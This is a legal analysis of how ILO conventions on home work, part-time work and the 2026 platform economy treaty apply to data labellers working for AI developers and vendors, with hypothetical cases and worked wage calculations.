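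The ILO places platform workers on a scale from independent to dependent. Artisans who sell their own goods on Etsy are independent, while micro-task workers, who have to accept the price offered, are at the dependent end. Freelancers who negotiate projects are in between, and may lose their independence once a single client controls and monitors most of their work. Many of Mercor's professionals probably belong in this middle group. Someone can also change category during the day. A labeller who tags images for a platform in the morning and designs websites for her own customers in the afternoon is a homeworker only in the morning.

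States do not have to follow this reading, because the 2021 report is research by ILO staff, not a ruling. The report also had little national practice to draw on. The ILO found no country with legislation on home-based platform work at the time, mainly because the work crosses borders and platforms usually classify the workers as self-employed.

### Who the employer is

Article 1(c) defines the employer as a person or company that, directly or through an intermediary, "gives out home work in pursuance of his or her business activity". In Case C this could be the subcontractor, the vendor or the AI developer. The Convention does not require the employer to have a contract with the homeworker.

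In 1995, the employers' delegates tried to delete this definition because they feared it would confuse employers with customers. They also asked when an intermediary might become an employer, and the Office answered that an intermediary would never be the homeworker's employer. Before the 1996 session, the Office added the reference to business activity. It explained that someone who has a suit made by a homeworker is a customer if they wear it themselves, but an employer if they sell it in their shop. The Office also read "business" to include governments and non-profit organisations. A university that orders labelled images for its research could therefore be an employer too.

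An AI developer resembles the shop owner in this example because it orders labels to build a product it will sell, writes the guidelines and sets the deadline. The ILO's 2021 report describes a micro-task platform as an intermediary, similar to the subcontracting factory or broker in the garment industry. If that is right, and an intermediary is never the employer, then the AI developer must be the employer in Case A. By the same argument, the developer is also the employer in Case C, rather than the subcontractor or the vendor.

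The opposing argument is that the vendor is also a shop owner, because it sells labelled data and gives out tasks to produce it. It also chooses the workers and sets their rates. The AI developer buys a service from another company and may not know whether the labellers are at home or in an office, so it is hard to say that it gives out *home* work. The suit example has only one buyer and one tailor, so it does not cover the case where a shop buys finished suits from a clothing company that uses homeworkers. The Office's 1996 draft also covered anyone who "causes home work to be given out", which would describe most AI developers. The final text omits these words, though it restores the reference to intermediaries.

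The drafting history cannot resolve this. The Office's remarks are not part of the treaty, and the employers' delegates refused to join the 1996 discussion of the Convention, partly because they objected to these definitions. Almost all of them abstained in the final vote, which was 246 to 14 with 152 abstentions.

Going by the Convention's wording alone, the vendor is the more likely employer if it sets the pay, picks the workers and decides who stays on a project. The case for treating the AI developer as the employer is stronger when the vendor does little more than supply people and the developer assigns tasks through its own system or dictates how long each one may take. Countries can designate either one as the employer in national law. Ecuador treats intermediaries who commission home work as employers, despite what the Office told the Conference in 1995.

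### What a state must do and what it must only promote

The Convention's clearest duties concern the state's own laws and institutions. Under Article 3, a state must adopt, carry out and periodically review a national policy to improve homeworkers' situation. This can be part of a broader employment policy, but the Committee of Experts told Finland that an equal-treatment clause in the labour code is not enough. The government must consult employers' and workers' organisations and, where they exist, organisations "concerned with homeworkers". The drafters chose this phrase so that women's and community groups could take part. The phrase would also fit a body like Kenya's Data Labelers Association.

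Article 7 requires states to apply their safety laws to home work, taking account of its special characteristics. They must also set the conditions under which they may prohibit certain types of home work for safety reasons. Thailand, for example, bans home work with hazardous materials, extreme heat or dangerous vibration. A state could use the same power to stop vendors from sending images of killings to people who work alone and may share the room with children. The ILO lists content moderation, which involves screening violent or pornographic material, among the health risks of home-based platform work.

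If a state permits intermediaries, Article 8 requires it to settle who is responsible for what, through legislation or court decisions, but the Convention does not prescribe how to divide the duties. A law that made the subcontractor in Case C responsible for everything would apparently comply, even if the subcontractor had no money to pay the worker. Article 9 also requires the state to have a system of inspection and to provide and apply adequate remedies, including penalties where appropriate.

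Equal treatment would be worth more to most labellers, but the duty is weaker. Under Article 4, the national policy must promote it "as far as possible", in eight areas in particular:

- the right to organise
- protection against discrimination
- safety and health
- pay
- statutory social security
- access to training
- the minimum working age
- maternity protection

Under Article 4, a homeworker's treatment is compared with that of wage earners in general. For pay, the comparison can be with people who do the same or similar work inside an enterprise, which in Case A might mean an office labeller in Manila. Article 4 only requires the government to work towards equality, so it does not entitle the woman in Case A to the same wage.

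Working time is not on the list. Several workers' organisations asked for it, but many governments and employers' organisations considered flexible hours the main advantage of home work. The Convention also has no rule on termination, so it gives no direct protection to labellers who lose their accounts. Recommendation 184 provides only that homeworkers should have the same protection as other workers of the same status, which may be very little for a genuine contractor.

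### Records, piece rates and costs under Recommendation 184

Recommendation 184 gives more practical guidance, advising states to register employers of homeworkers and any intermediaries. It also advises that employers notify the authorities when they first give out home work and keep a list of the people who do it. If labelling vendors did this, governments could start to count home-based labellers.

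Homeworkers should also receive information on their conditions, in writing or in another appropriate way. This includes details of the employer and any intermediary, the pay and the type of work. Such information could have helped the Kenyan labellers who said they had worked directly for OpenAI. It would not necessarily have told Katya, the former journalist on a Mercor project, who "the client" was, because if Mercor was her employer, the rule would not require it to name the AI developer.

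For each assignment, the employer should record the time allowed, the rate of pay, any costs and deductions, the gross and net pay and the date of payment, and give the homeworker a copy. This record can be used to check a piece rate against the minimum wage. The Government of Ontario gives the example of a homeworker who received $350 in piece-work pay for 25 hours in October 2025, or $14 an hour. The Canadian province's minimum for homeworkers was $19.35 an hour, so the employer owed another $133.75. A platform that already tracks the time spent on each task could do this calculation automatically.

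Recommendation 184 calls for minimum wage rates for home work. Rates should preferably be set by collective bargaining, or failing that by the authorities or other wage-fixing machinery. Individual agreement between homeworker and employer is the last resort, because homeworkers generally have little bargaining power. Someone paid by the piece should earn a rate comparable to that of a worker in the employer's own enterprise or, if there is no such worker, in another enterprise in the same industry and region. The second comparison would help with platforms that have no office labellers.

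The ILO suggests that methods for setting fair piece rates in manufacturing could also work for micro-tasks, with some adjustment. One comes from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities. It involves timing at least five homeworkers of ordinary speed, preferably in their homes, with allowance for rest, setting up and administration. The employer then adds 20 per cent so that slower workers can also reach the minimum wage:

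piece rate = (hourly minimum wage × 1.2) ÷ average number of pieces per hour

Suppose the minimum wage is $2 an hour and the labellers average 40 tasks an hour. The formula gives six cents a task. A slower labeller who completes 34 tasks earns $2.04, just above the minimum. Without the extra 20 per cent, the rate would be five cents and she would earn $1.70. But even at six cents a task, an average labeller who spends 15 minutes of each hour waiting for work completes only 30 tasks and earns $1.80, which is below the minimum.

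Recommendation 184 does not clearly solve this problem. Under it, employers should compensate homeworkers for costs such as energy, communications and maintaining equipment, and for time spent on activities such as maintaining machines, sorting and packing. On this basis, a labeller could ask her employer to pay part of her electricity and internet bills. She might also argue that reading new guidelines is similar to sorting materials, but that argument is harder to make for time spent waiting for a task. Mauritius's rules for homeworkers go further and count time spent waiting at home for the employer to provide work as working time.

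The text applies more easily to rejected tasks. National law should protect homeworkers from unjustified deductions for defective work. The Conference added this safeguard, reasoning that work may deserve payment even if it does not exactly meet the standard. A platform that keeps a usable label but refuses to pay for it because of a small error would go against this guidance. Homeworkers should be paid on delivery of each assignment or at regular intervals of no more than a month, and the employer and any intermediary should share liability for that pay.

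The Convention does not cover working time, but under the Recommendation, deadlines should allow homeworkers daily and weekly rest comparable to that of other workers. The Recommendation also provides that national law should set conditions for paid holidays and sick leave. In the six-week order for 100,000 rankings described earlier, the AI developer sets the deadline. A vendor or subcontractor could protect labellers' rest by hiring more of them, which costs money, or by getting more time, which needs the developer's consent.

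## The Part-Time Work Convention applied to labellers on short or irregular hours

The Part-Time Work Convention ties the treatment of part-time workers to that of full-time workers who do similar work. It does not set a wage, a maximum working week or a minimum holiday. A labeller on short hours therefore benefits only if she can find a comparable full-time worker who is treated better than she is.

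### Finding a full-time worker to compare with

The ILO's *Part-Time Work Convention, 1994* defines a part-time worker as an employed person whose normal hours are shorter than those of a comparable full-time worker. It sets no fixed number of hours, so someone who works 38 hours a week is part-time if comparable full-time workers work 45 hours, but not if they work 38.

The comparable full-time worker must have the same type of employment relationship as the part-timer and do the same or similar work. They must also work in the same establishment, such as the vendor's office. If nobody there qualifies, the comparison is with someone elsewhere in the enterprise or, failing that, in the same branch of activity.

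In Case B, the labeller is an employee who works 20 hours a week in a Nairobi office. Finding a comparable full-time worker is easy if colleagues there label for 40 hours a week on the same kind of five-month contract. It is harder if only permanent staff work full time, because the Convention does not define a "type" of employment relationship and the vendor could argue that permanent and temporary contracts are different types. She could then look for a full-time worker on a temporary contract in the vendor's other offices or, failing that, at another labelling firm. A comparison with another firm depends on how the branch of activity is defined. Some African labellers have contracts as customer service representatives, so a vendor might propose call centres as the branch.

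Kenya, the Philippines and India are not among the 21 states that have ratified the Convention, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention concerning Part-Time Work*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. The Government of Kenya (2001) declined to ratify because it thought the Convention better suited to countries with very low unemployment. It also thought parts of the text conflicted with Kenyan employment law and with established practice on union membership.

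Convention 175 protects the labeller in Case A only if a court or labour authority first decides that she is an employee, whereas Convention 177 can cover a worker who is neither an employee nor truly independent. Even after a ruling in her favour, she would need a comparable full-time employee. If the platform treats all its labellers as contractors, it has none, and she would have to find one elsewhere in the same branch of activity, perhaps among office labellers in Manila.

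Case C is doubtful on almost every point. The labeller may be an employee, but with nothing in writing she would struggle to prove it or to show her normal hours. The subcontractor may have no full-time staff to compare her with. The vendor's office workers belong to a different enterprise, so she could be compared with them only at the branch stage. Under the Convention, the basic wages being compared must be calculated by the same method, whether by the hour, by performance or by the piece. The subcontractor pays her by the batch, which is hard to compare with an hourly wage.

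### What a part-timer is due

The Convention requires that part-time workers receive the same protection as full-time workers for rights that cannot be scaled to hours, such as the right to join a union. For most other matters it requires equivalent conditions, and a state may let employers reduce related payments in proportion to hours or earnings.

| Subject | What the part-timer is due | Can a state withhold it below a threshold of hours or earnings? |
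|---|---|---|
| Organising, collective bargaining and acting as a workers' representative | The same protection | No |
| Safety and health; discrimination | The same protection | No |
| Basic wage | At least the full-timer's rate, in proportion | No |
| Maternity protection | Equivalent conditions | Only for measures under statutory social security |
| Dismissal, paid leave, public holidays and sick leave | Equivalent conditions | Yes |
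| Work-based statutory social security | Equivalent conditions | Yes, except for employment injury benefits |

Suppose a full-time labeller works 40 hours a week at $3 an hour and has 160 hours of paid leave a year. A colleague with 16 hours works 40 per cent of the full-time week:

weekly wage = 16 × $3 = $48

yearly leave = 160 × (16 ÷ 40) = 64 hours

Both workers can take four weeks off, because the part-timer works 16 hours a week and 64 hours of leave covers four of those weeks. *Part-time work*, a European Union guide for employers, uses the same calculation, under which someone who works half the hours earns half the annual leave.

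The $48 is a minimum for the basic wage only. The ILO's *Part-Time Work Recommendation, 1994 (No. 182)* adds that part-timers should share equitably in any other payments that comparable full-timers receive, which would include a bonus for accurate labels. The Convention forbids lower basic pay only where the sole reason is that the person works part time, so a vendor could still pay the full-timer more for, say, working in a scarcer language.

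Equal treatment does little for part-timers if the full-timers are also badly off. The labeller in Case B has no ground for complaint under the Convention if full-timers in her office also have five-month contracts that end before regular benefits begin. Recommendation 182 provides only that part-timers should not need longer service than full-timers to qualify.

### Unpaid waiting

Now suppose the part-timer also spends four unpaid hours a week at her desk waiting for tasks. She still receives $48, but for 20 hours, so her effective wage falls to $2.40 an hour.

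Whether the Convention covers this depends on how the vendor treats the full-timer's waiting time. If his 40 paid hours include it, she has a good argument that the vendor pays him for waiting but not her. At the same rate, her 20 hours should earn $60. The vendor could reply that her basic wage is still $3 an hour and that it pays everyone for their scheduled hours. But if the full-timer also waits without pay, for ten hours on top of his 40, his effective wage is $120 ÷ 50, or $2.40, the same as hers. The Convention offers no remedy in that case because the two are equally underpaid.

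Older ILO treaties on working hours are more useful here. Convention 30 of 1930, on commerce and offices, defines hours of work as time "at the disposal of the employer". In *Working Time and ILO Standard-Setting on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2024), McCann, a law professor at Durham University, argues that this definition already includes waiting during a shift, as in many other jobs, and that employers should pay for that time in full. On that reading, the part-timer works 20 hours and is due 80 hours of leave as well as the $60. But Convention 175 does not define hours of work, so she would need a national law with a similar definition, or a state bound by Convention 30.

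Whether standby at home counts as working time is less clear. For the Committee of Experts, it depends on how far standby keeps the worker from personal activities, so a labeller who must accept a task within two minutes has a much stronger claim than one who can answer that evening.

### Exclusions and thresholds

Article 3 lets a state exclude categories of workers or establishments, wholly or partly, if applying the Convention to them would raise "particular problems of a substantial nature". The government must first consult the employers' and workers' organisations concerned, then give the ILO its reasons. The Netherlands used this article to exclude people who do domestic work in private households for less than three days a week, but only from social security and one article of a 1945 decree on employment relations. A government might seek a similar exclusion for home-based labellers,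 arguing that inspectors cannot easily check hours in private homes.

Under Article 8, a state can also withhold some benefits from part-timers whose hours or earnings fall below a threshold. If it set the threshold for paid leave at 18 hours a week, the labeller with 16 hours would lose her 64 hours of leave, but the state would still have to protect her $3 rate and her right to organise. If her four waiting hours counted as work, she would be above the threshold and keep the leave.

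Earnings thresholds are harder for low-paid annotators to meet than for specialists. An expert paid $100 an hour reaches a threshold of $60 a week in 36 minutes, while an annotator paid $3 an hour needs 20 hours.

The Convention requires thresholds to be low enough not to exclude "an unduly large percentage" of part-timers, but it gives no figure. States must review the thresholds periodically, and Recommendation 182 calls for lowering them over time. The Recommendation also advises states to add up the hours from all of a person's jobs when deciding who qualifies for social security. This would help the Kenyan labellers who hold three jobs at once. Someone with three 16-hour jobs works 48 hours a week but could fall below an 18-hour threshold in each. The advice does not extend to paid leave, so this worker might still get none.

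### Hours that change from week to week

Labelling hours often rise and fall with orders. The Convention allows normal hours to be averaged over "a given period of employment", but does not specify the length of that period. Suppose a labeller works 45 hours a week on a six-week project and then has no work for six weeks. She is a full-timer if her hours are averaged over the project alone, but a part-timer if they are averaged over all 12 weeks, which gives 22.5 hours a week. The comparable EU rule caps the averaging period at one year.

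If a vendor loses a client and puts its whole full-time staff on 20 hours a week for two months, the Convention still treats them as full-time workers because the cut is temporary. For a lasting change, it requires measures "where appropriate" to keep transfers between full-time and part-time work voluntary. Under the Recommendation, refusing such a transfer should not in itself be a valid reason for dismissal, but the firm's operational needs may be, and a vendor that has just lost its largest client could easily cite them.

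The Convention has no rule on schedules, but Recommendation 182 advises employers to consider workers' interests when setting hours, and to tell part-timers their specific conditions in writing or in another way that fits national practice. Changes to an agreed schedule, and work beyond it, should be subject to restrictions and prior notice "as far as possible", but the Recommendation specifies no notice period. A vendor that receives tasks overnight from a client in California could say that a day's notice is impossible, though it could also keep a small reserve of tasks for quiet shifts.

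If the labeller with 16 hours works 24 in a week when an order is due, Recommendation 182 leaves compensation for the extra eight to negotiation. EU law gives part-timers more protection. *ECJ ruling on overtime pay of part-time employees* (Angene, 2024) describes a German collective agreement that paid overtime rates only for hours above a full-timer's monthly total. The European Court of Justice held in July 2024 that this treated part-timers less favourably.

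### On-call and zero-hours work

Under a zero-hours contract, a form of on-call work, the employer does not have to offer any hours. The Convention does not mention these contracts, and the Committee of Experts does not appear to have ruled on whether a full-time worker with fixed hours can be the comparable worker for someone on one.

The closest ruling comes from EU law, which has a similar definition of a part-time worker. In the European Court of Justice's *Nicole Wippel v Peek & Cloppenburg GmbH & Co. KG* (2004), an Austrian employee had an on-demand contract. Her employer told her to expect about three days a week and two Saturdays a month but guaranteed nothing, and she could refuse any offer without giving a reason. She claimed €11,929, the difference between her actual earnings and what she would have earned if she had worked as much every month as in her busiest, when she worked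 about 123 hours.

The Court accepted that such a worker could fall within the EU rules on part-time work. But the firm's full-timers had to work 38.5 hours a week and could not refuse work, so the Court considered their employment relationship to be of a different type. She therefore had no comparable full-timer and could not show less favourable treatment.

The labeller in Case A can decline tasks, so this reasoning could defeat her claim even if a court reclassified her as an employee. She might answer that she has little real freedom to refuse if the platform sends fewer tasks to people who decline them. The ruling also does not bind the ILO, and the Convention allows comparison across the branch of activity, where another firm might employ full-timers on call. British judges have taken a broader view of what counts as the same type of contract. According to Mondaq's *Zero hours working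 and part time discrimination claims*, an appeal tribunal allowed a lecturer on a zero-hours contract to compare himself with a full-time colleague.

States that have ratified the Convention treat on-call work differently. In Australia, part-time employees get paid annual and sick leave in proportion to their hours, while casual employees get none, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman, the workplace regulator. Casuals instead get a 25 per cent pay loading, which also replaces redundancy pay and notice. Ruskin (2024) traces this loading to an industrial case of 2000.

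At the $3 rate used above, the loading would raise a casual labeller's pay to $3.75 an hour, or $60 for a 16-hour week. If she worked 48 weeks and took four off unpaid, she would earn $2,880 a year. The part-timer with paid leave would earn $2,496, which is $384 less. The casual labeller would lose that advantage if she went another six and a half weeks without work.

The Australian Government's *National Interest Analysis* (2010) argued that Australia already complied because part-timers received proportionate basic pay and paid leave, but it did not discuss casuals. The ACTU, the national union federation, welcomed ratification but said that over half of Australia's part-timers were casuals and "not protected under this convention". The Convention has no general exception for casual work, but the ACTU may be right in practice about leave if the comparable worker for a part-time casual is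 a full-time casual, who has no paid leave either.

The Netherlands ratified the Convention in 2001, yet Burri, Heeger-Hertter and Rossetti (2018) found that on-call work was the country's largest and least regulated form of flexible employment. Dutch law has since become stricter. Employees without guaranteed hours have a right to the minimum wage and annual leave, according to *Zero-hours contract in the Netherlands*. The government reported to the Council of Europe that they can refuse a call made less than four days ahead, unless a collective agreement sets another period. After 12 months, the employer must offer fixed hours based on the average worked, as Van Dam describes in *The Netherlands the flexibility of an on call contract*.

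The Netherlands will abolish zero-hours contracts for regular employees from 1 January 2028 and replace them with contracts that set a minimum and a maximum number of hours. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that employers will have to pay for at least the minimum and that workers can refuse to exceed the maximum. Students and teenagers who work alongside their studies can still have zero-hours contracts, so a vendor that recruits at universities could keep using them.

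In Finland, which ratified the Convention in 1999, employers with a steady need for labour have not been able to impose variable hours since June 2018. For example, the law firm Fondia says that an employer that regularly needs someone for 20 hours a week must offer a 20-hour contract instead of one for 0 to 20 hours. PAM, a Finnish union, says the hours worked over the previous six months can show that the agreed minimum is too low. An employer that wants variable hours must also describe when and how much it will need the worker, according to YTK's *Variable working hours*.

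Under the Finnish rule, a vendor that had given a labeller about 16 hours a week for six months would find it hard to keep her on a contract with a minimum of zero hours. It could argue that its need for labour is not steady, because the AI developer can end the project at any time. That argument would be harder for a vendor with several clients, since it can move labellers between projects.

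## The 2026 Platform Economy Convention and labelling done through platforms

The Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (No. 193) covers platform workers whether they are employees or self-employed. To be covered, the labeller in Case A therefore only has to show that a digital labour platform organises or facilitates her work. Her employment status still affects what she is owed, because the Convention guarantees the minimum wage only to employees.

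### A treaty without its Recommendation

The ILO's Governing Body put platform work on the Conference agenda in March 2023. The 2025 Conference got through only about 15 per cent of the draft, according to *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025) by the World Employment Confederation, the employment agencies' international association. Apart from definitions and scope, delegates settled only one provision, on automated systems.

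Some comments on the next draft called for a shorter Convention that set out principles and gave states more flexibility. The International Labour Office moved some of the detail, including bans on processing data about workers' private conversations or union membership, into a draft Recommendation. The ILO's *Realizing Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, a set of training slides, shows that the draft Recommendation also covered maximum hours, minimum rest and the freedom to decline a task or log off without retaliation.

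The Conference did not adopt the Recommendation. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) attributes this to a lack of time, and the World Employment Confederation's *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026) to controversy over the subject. Sangam Tripathy, an adviser to a federation of Indian app-based drivers, writes in Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* that the Recommendation should return for adoption in two to three years. Until then, governments have no agreed guidance on matters such as a platform labeller's working hours.

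The final bargaining also left few records. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto who assisted the workers' delegates, reports that the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated several articles in private, including those on automated decisions and lost accounts. He concludes in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) that the wording of these articles matters more than their history. Governments disliked the procedure, and the European Union complained in its closing statement, *ILC114* (2026), that they had received the agreement as a "fait accompli".

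### Whether the three cases involve a platform

Under Article 1 of the text the ILO adopted, a digital labour platform uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work. The work must provide a service at the request of a "recipient or requestor", online or in a particular place. A platform worker is anyone "employed or engaged" to do such work, whatever their employment status. The equally authoritative French version, in the ILO's trilingual edition, is even more explicit, referring to a person engaged "à quelque titre que ce soit" (in any capacity whatever).

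Case A fits this definition because the platform's software distributes tasks and evaluates the results, and the AI developer requests the service. Human Rights Watch names data labelling as an example of work the Convention covers, and the ILO slides list tagging and object classification.

In Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026), three civil society groups nevertheless warned that the reference to a request could limit the Convention to marketplaces that connect workers with consumers, and exclude work that passes through subcontractors. The Conference kept the phrase, but Article 1 also defines intermediaries, including those in a subcontracting chain between platform and worker. That definition would have little purpose if the Convention excluded such chains.

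Websites that only carry advertisements are probably not platforms under the Convention, and De Stefano finds support for this in the negotiating record. Crossing Hurdles, whose advertisement led Katya to Mercor, would fall outside the Convention if all it did was advertise. A site that also matches, ranks or pays workers would have a weaker case for exclusion.

Case B is harder to classify. The definition does not exclude salaried staff, offices or outsourcing firms. The Nairobi vendor organises the labeller's work and provides a service requested by the AI developer, so whether it is a platform depends on whether it uses automated decision-making. It is not a platform if a supervisor hands out the files and checks the labels, but it fits the wording of Article 1 if software chooses each labeller's next task, scores her accuracy and removes low scorers from the project.

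The vendor could object that this reading would turn many ordinary call centres into platforms, which is not what most people mean by the platform economy. The Convention does not specify how many decisions a system must make for a firm to count as a platform. According to the European Union, negotiators shared the understanding that platforms "play a material role in the organisation of work", and that "facilitation" refers only to work by people who are not employees. On this view, a platform can have employees if it organises their work, but the statement does not explain how such a platform differs from an ordinary employer with similar software. An outsourcing firm whose managers make the decisions is therefore probably outside the Convention, but it is unclear whether a firm run largely by software is covered.

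The labeller in Case B might also be covered through another company's system, such as the one Microsoft hosts for vendors. If that system qualified as a platform and her employer supplied labour to it, the employer would be an intermediary and she would be a platform worker.

In Case C, whether the Convention covers the labeller depends on the vendor above the subcontractor. If that vendor is a platform, she is covered even without a written contract, because the Convention extends to the informal economy. If the vendor is an outsourcing firm that emails files to the subcontractor, there may be no platform in the chain. The labeller may not know which kind of vendor it is, because she deals only with the subcontractor.

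Article 2 also lets states exclude limited categories of platforms or workers from the Convention's scope where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise. States must first consult employers' and workers' organisations, then explain the exclusion to the ILO and, where practicable, extend coverage over time. An official of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), quoted in The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO*, warned that some categories of workers could lose out.

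### Disturbing images and the right to stop

Article 4 requires states to take steps to prevent accidents, diseases and "any other injuries" to platform workers' health that arise from their work, but it does not mention mental health. In its comments on an earlier draft, ITUC (2025) asked for explicit wording on psychosocial and ergonomic risks, and for platforms themselves to have the duty to prevent harm. Under the adopted text, each state divides the responsibilities among public authorities, platforms, workers and others, and can take employment status into account.

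De Stefano argues that a state may adapt these protections for the self-employed but cannot exclude them, and lists online content among the risks of platform work. Online content seems to belong on that list, because trauma from images of killings is an injury to health in the ordinary sense. But the article leaves national law to decide whether a labelling platform must limit daily exposure, blur images or pay for counselling.

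Under Article 5, states must ensure that a platform worker can leave, without undue consequences, a situation that she reasonably believes presents "an imminent and serious danger" to her life or health. She must inform the platform without delay. De Stefano would apply this to harmful online content, and considers penalties from automated systems to be among the consequences covered. On this reading, a labeller who refuses a batch of violent videos could object if the platform's software lowers her score and sends her fewer tasks.

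The word "imminent" may be an obstacle for a labeller because, unlike a delivery rider facing a storm, she may become distressed gradually, over months of viewing images that would each seem bearable alone. Her claim would be stronger if she already had a diagnosis of trauma and the platform sent her more of the same material.

### Employee or contractor

Article 9 requires states to take appropriate measures to ensure that platform workers have the correct employment status, "guided mainly by the facts" of the work and the pay. According to De Stefano, this is the first ILO Convention to contain this principle, which previously appeared in Recommendation 198. The Convention still allows genuine self-employment and leaves the test for employment status to national law, so Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026) overstates its effect when it says the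 agreement ensures that platforms can no longer avoid the minimum wage by classifying workers as contractors.

Tripathy counts the article as a loss. An earlier draft had "primarily" instead of "mainly", and employers also secured the words "among other elements". Tripathy fears that ride-hailing companies that charge drivers a subscription could use that phrase to deny being employers. Vogt responds that the change from "primarily" to "mainly" may have no legal effect, because the French and Spanish versions use words meaning "primarily". The phrase "among other elements" is more open to dispute. De Stefano thinks it should cover only evidence of how the relationship works in practice, such as how far the worker is integrated into the platform's business.

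The Convention does not require a presumption of employment, under which the platform would have to prove that a worker is independent. Privacy International and its co-signatories had proposed such a presumption for cases where a platform controls pay, task allocation, monitoring and deactivation. Vogt argues that a state with widespread misclassification would struggle to comply without a presumption or something equally effective. The Nation Thailand reports that Roberto Suarez Santos, secretary-general of the International Organisation of Employers, welcomed the agreement because it lets each country determine workers' employment status under its own laws and criteria.

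Without a presumption, the labeller in Case A would probably have to prove the platform's control herself, although the evidence is in software that she cannot inspect. Articles 13 and 16 could help her. Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers about automated monitoring and evaluation, and Article 16 allows workers to ask for access to their personal data. Records of her timed tasks, ratings and screen captures could support a claim that she is an employee.

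### The minimum wage gap

Article 10 requires states to ensure that all platform workers receive, in full and on time, what they are owed under the law, a collective agreement or their contract. Employees must also get at least the applicable minimum wage, not counting tips, and compensation for expenses in line with national law and practice. For workers who are not employees, states only have to "give consideration" to similar measures.

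A government could comply by considering a minimum wage for self-employed labellers and deciding against it. Privacy International described the earlier draft as requiring states to extend the protections "to the extent possible and as appropriate", and thought even this wording set no enforceable minimum. Vogt calls the final version the Convention's major compromise. De Stefano values it because it brings self-employed platform workers' pay under wage policy, but it does not entitle them to any particular rate.

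Suppose the labeller in Case A completes 900 tasks in a week at six cents each and earns $54. She spends 30 hours on the tasks and 10 hours waiting for them. The minimum wage is $2 an hour.

| Her status and the hours counted | Minimum for the week | Extra pay due |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, with no minimum wage | None | $0 |
| Employee, task time only | 30 × $2 = $60 | $6 |
| Employee, task and waiting time | 40 × $2 = $80 | $26 |

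If $4 of the $54 were an internet allowance, only $50 would count as pay, because the Convention's definition of remuneration excludes compensation for expenses. She would then be due another $10 or $30 as an employee.

The Convention does not settle which hours count toward pay. ITUC wanted pay to cover all the time that workers are at a platform's disposal. The adopted definition refers to the amount due "in exchange for the work performed", which a platform could interpret as covering only the time spent on tasks.

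Article 10 refers to the applicable minimum "if any", so even an employee may gain nothing from it in a country with no minimum wage for labelling, such as Kenya.

Under Article 11, platforms must give workers timely, accurate and understandable information on their pay and deductions. A labeller could learn from this that a platform had paid for only five minutes of a ten-minute task, but the article would not require the platform to pay for the other five. Tripathy objects that the new wording could permit a single disclosure, whereas an earlier draft required the information "at regular intervals". That reading seems unlikely where pay changes from task to task, because a single notice could not accurately state later deductions.

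For social security, Article 12 compares platform workers with others who have the same employment status. If the self-employed in a country have no sickness insurance, a self-employed labeller there can be left without it. The earlier version compared platform workers with workers "in a comparable situation", which might have included employees doing similar labelling. De Stefano points out that states remain free to offer more. Article 8 requires states to facilitate the formalisation of platform work, including the registration of self-employed workers, which could help governments count data labellers.

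### Automated decisions and lost accounts

Platforms must give the information required by Article 13 to workers before they start, and also to workers' representatives. They must also explain how far the automated systems affect working conditions or access to work. A critique published by Bot Populi objects that the article does not require platforms to disclose which data a system uses or what it is designed to achieve. The article also contains no express duty to tell existing workers when the system changes. A labeller might therefore know that software scores her work but not that slow answers now lower her score.

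Article 15 gives workers two ways to challenge automated decisions. On request, a worker can get a written explanation of a significant decision that harms her working arrangements and access to work. She can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", if the decision withholds money due to her, suspends or deactivates her account, or ends her engagement. If she simply receives fewer tasks, she may be entitled to an explanation but not to a review.

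States must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in both procedures. Tripathy regards this as weaker than the human review in the earlier draft, and according to the Bot Populi critique, a company might just have someone approve the computer's decision. De Stefano and Vogt argue that the reviewer must be able to change the outcome. The European Union's statement that the Convention establishes "the principle of human review" somewhat supports their view. On their reading, a template reply like the one an Outlier worker received after a suspension would not be enough.

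Article 15 also applies only to automated decisions, so a platform could try to avoid it by arguing that its software merely recommended a suspension and an employee made the decision. Bot Populi's critics doubt that self-employed workers can use these rights, because the article refers to employment status. De Stefano argues more convincingly that the article lets a state consider status when it designs the procedure but does not exclude anyone on that basis.

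Article 14 requires states to ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly and in line with fundamental rights at work, including freedom of association and freedom from discrimination. Tripathy regrets that an earlier version placed this duty directly on platforms. De Stefano interprets the article as a call for "decent work by design". On this reading, before introducing a rating system, a labelling platform would have to check, for example, whether the system penalises people who refuse to label violent images.

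Article 17 prohibits account suspensions, deactivations and terminations based on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". The draft that Privacy International criticised had "unjustified" instead of "unlawful". De Stefano argues that unlawful grounds include arbitrary decisions that break a general duty of good faith, and that the article also covers hidden restrictions on a worker's access to tasks. On this reading, a cap on tasks for one nationality, such as the one Venezuelan labellers described, could be open to challenge. Tripathy claims that platforms must justify their decisions, but the article does not place the burden of proof on them.

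The article would not have helped Katya when her project ended after two days. Losing a client is usually a lawful reason to stop work, and the Convention requires neither notice nor severance pay.

### Five changes sought for data workers

Before the vote, Salim Wagner and colleagues recommended five changes to make the Convention more useful to data workers. The adopted text includes none of them in full.

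| Change sought | What the Convention provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit protection of mental health | Prevention of "any other injuries" to health | Any mention of mental health or psychosocial risk |
| Limits on non-disclosure agreements | Freedom of association and collective bargaining | A rule on these agreements |
| Pay for training, waiting and preparation | Full payment of sums already due | A definition of paid time |
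| Wider human review of rejected tasks | Review of automated decisions that withhold sums due | Rules on partly completed work and ownership of outputs |
| Work histories that workers can take to other platforms | Access to personal data and policies to encourage skills | Recognition or transfer of work records |

Labellers might still challenge some non-disclosure agreements through the right to organise. An agreement that stops colleagues from discussing their pay makes collective bargaining very difficult. But Article 24 also requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a platform could cite this to defend an agreement that covers its guidelines or clients. De Stefano says the clause cannot justify withholding information that workers or inspectors need. An agreement could satisfy both concerns by protecting a client's images and unreleased products while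 allowing labellers to talk about pay, hours and health.

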